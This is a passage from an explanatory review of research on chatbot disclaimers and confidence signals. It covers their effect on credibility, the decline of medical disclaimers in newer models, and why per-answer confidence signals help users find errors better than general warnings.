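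| Introduction | Credibility of neutral article (1–7) | Credibility of emotional article (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed strengths | 5.90 | 5.01 |
| Stressed weaknesses | 5.65 | 4.85 |
| Neutral | 5.79 | 4.64 |

The difference between stressing strengths and stressing weaknesses wasn't statistically significant. An emotional tone in the articles mattered far more, lowering credibility by almost a full point.

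These figures come from 341 people who had understood the introduction. The researchers recruited 657 and excluded 284 for wrongly describing its message, although the question came immediately after the text. Some of those excluded may have read it carefully and still chosen the wrong description, because people tended to see even the neutral version as praise. Even so, ordinary users have less reason to read a line of small print than paid participants have to read an introduction.

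A label can make more difference when it gives readers new information. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labeling content as AI-made lowered people's estimates of its accuracy, though it had limited wider effects. Readers of an online article may not know that an AI wrote it, whereas chatbot users already know they are reading AI output and have probably seen the same warning many times.

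Warnings may also work better when they tell people what to do. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, gave people medical problems for which assistants such as Siri and Alexa were known to give potentially harmful advice. Some replies, chosen at random, included a message not to act on the advice without first talking to a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who heard this message were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Caution was justified for these problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often such a message would send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

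### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include more warnings in their medical answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% of those from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

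GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The paper also reports that the share of medical images for which models included disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash included them for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and the simple average for the four 2025 models is about 10%.

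Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or qualified to give medical advice, so "Please see your doctor" didn't count. When Reis and colleagues gave four models 227 real patients' questions in July 2025, 97% of the answers advised consulting a professional, and the advice was stronger for more urgent cases. So the models were still telling people to see a doctor, even though they had mostly stopped saying they weren't doctors themselves.

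Newer models still add disclaimers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covers questions about back pain, ten models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added health disclaimers to 82.8% of their answers to written questions, but only 28% when the task involved images.

How much users lose when disclaimers disappear depends partly on whether the disclaimers were more common on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation, across ten invented cases, between how often DeepSeek R1's answers included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

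People seem to respond more to the advice than to the disclaimer. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 short chatbot conversations about health. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across conversations with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 89% across those without one. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for a chatbot that said heartburn is never dangerous, which 77% of people had recognised as inaccurate.

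The conversations also differed in tone, but people rated the chatbot as sounding about equally confident whichever tone it used. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.9 when the wording was meant to be confident and 5.0 when it was meant to be tentative. The ratings differed much more by accuracy, averaging 5.4 for accurate advice and 4.0 for inaccurate advice. People may have been rating how convincing the advice was. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently.

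### Why general warnings and specific signals do different things

A standing warning applies equally to every answer, as did Li and colleagues' statement that an AI's confidence scores were too high. A user who heeds the warning will likewise accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and will be no better at telling them apart.

General doubt about a chatbot's answers can help if it leads people to check them, but it doesn't help people choose which ones to check first. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20. The table shows how many errors the user would find on average, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width.

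| How the user chooses 20 answers to check | Errors found |
|---|---|
| At random, after a general warning | 4 |
| By how convincing the answers seem (AUC 0.60) | 6 |
| By a confidence signal with an AUC of 0.75 | 9 |
| By a confidence signal with an AUC of 0.85 | 12 |

The second row uses roughly the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues found for people who read chatbots' explanations, and the last two fall within the usual range for models' own confidence signals. Even the best of these signals would leave eight errors undetected, but it would triple the number found with the same amount of checking, which a general warning can't do however prominent it is.

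The benefit depends on users following the signal, which people in the 5,151-person experiment barely did. A user who had to choose which answers to check would have more reason to follow it. A misleading signal would also do more damage than a general warning. If a developer marked its chatbot's most profitable recommendations "high confidence" regardless of the evidence, users would check the other answers instead.

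### When admitting limits raises or lowers trust

General statements about AI's limits reduce trust only slightly and can increase it. In the third experiment in *Always Check Important Information!*, readers found texts more credible after a disclaimer about AI's limitations than after a basic disclaimer or none. A disclaimer about AI's strengths had the same effect, so any detailed information about the technology may have reassured readers, not just candour about its limits.

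Warnings about the particular system or answer a user is looking at are more likely to lower trust. People trusted an AI less when Li and colleagues told them that its confidence scores were wrong, and the low-confidence labels in the 5,151-person experiment made answers seem less accurate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with its answers.

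Admitting doubt may protect some of users' trust if the answer proves wrong. One of the young people Warren and colleagues interviewed said of such a case, "at least I understood that it was low confidence". Another said that a confident error would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. They were imagining their reactions, and people don't always act as they predict. Admitting doubt would also protect trust only among users who discover the error, while a low-confidence label lowers trust among everyone who sees it.

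A company that chose its warnings by their effect on trust would therefore have reason to prefer a general statement about AI's limits over a mark on each doubtful answer. The general statement would look open and might satisfy the company's lawyers, but it would not reveal the system's estimate of whether a given answer is right, so users would still not know which answers to check.
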